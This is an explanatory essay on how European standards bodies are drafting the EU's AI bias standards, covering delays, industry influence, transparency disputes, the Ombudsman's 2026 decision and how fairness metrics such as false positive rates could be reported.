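Europe has gone furthest in giving such decisions to standards writers, and there are good arguments for this. Members of parliament rarely have the technical knowledge required, such as how to calculate a false positive rate. Davis and Schmidt add that lawmakers can keep the law general while a body that can act faster fills in the details and revises them as the technology changes. A company that follows a cited standard also has more certainty about whether it meets the legal requirements, and can use the same bias tests throughout the EU instead of preparing separate ones for each country.

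The argument from speed looks weaker given that the bias standard was still a draft more than three years after the Commission's first request in May 2023. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This suggests that the experts the argument relies on are hard to find.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, and to allow a draft that passes its public enquiry to skip the second vote, with any comments left for the next version. For example, an equality organisation might point out during the enquiry that a draft lets companies test for sex and race bias separately without testing for the two in combination. If the draft passes anyway, companies could gain a presumption of conformity from a text with that fault, and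 the correction would wait for the next edition. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, but that would cause another delay.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that large technology companies dominate the committee writing the standards. The Commission replied that the work needs industry expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public bodies, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

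That survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible people. If everyone who didn't respond worked for industry, the share could be as low as 38% (74 of 195). The true share is probably higher, but a headcount doesn't measure influence. In slides for a seminar held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), trade unionists complained that only "professional" standards writers can afford to take part. The unions can give an official opinion on a draft, but the slides describe this right as having "limited teeth". National bodies vote, and the unions don't have an expert in each of the 34 countries. But a small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management, and a consumer group has experts in every working group. The EU also gives the trade unions an average of €366,000 a year for their work on all kinds of standards.

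Outsiders can't easily check who influenced a standard. Committee rules keep working documents confidential and forbid participants from revealing one another's employers without consent. National bodies sell the finished standards. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only after a standard appears in the Official Journal, so people could get free access to the rules on bias only once it is too late to influence them. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in a letter (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026) that the court didn't decide whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants.

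The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission meaningfully reviews what the standards contain, and she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. This answers the charge that nobody supervises the committee, but more openness now depends on the Commission persuading those bodies.

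Even an open and balanced committee would have difficulty writing a standard for bias, because bias depends on context. Davis and Schmidt warn that the standard could be too vague to help anyone or too rigid to suit the many uses of AI. They also say the committee must either settle the contested questions itself, which it arguably has no right to do, or look for a consensus that may not exist among people with opposing interests.

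The Commission responds that it checks whether standards meet the law, while the committee decides only their technical content. But technical and legal questions can't always be separated. The dispute over COMPAS showed that a tool can be equally precise across groups and still have unequal false positive rates. If a committee chose precision as the measure of fairness, that seemingly technical choice would also allow innocent people in one group to be falsely accused more often than those in another.

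A standards committee could leave others to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, as NIST does in its face recognition tests. Its bias standard could require developers to report each group's selection rate, false positive rate and false negative rate, with the uncertainty in each, and to explain why they accept the gaps that remain. Technical experts are well qualified to write those requirements. Legislators and courts would then have to set the legal limit, and they could do so in public.
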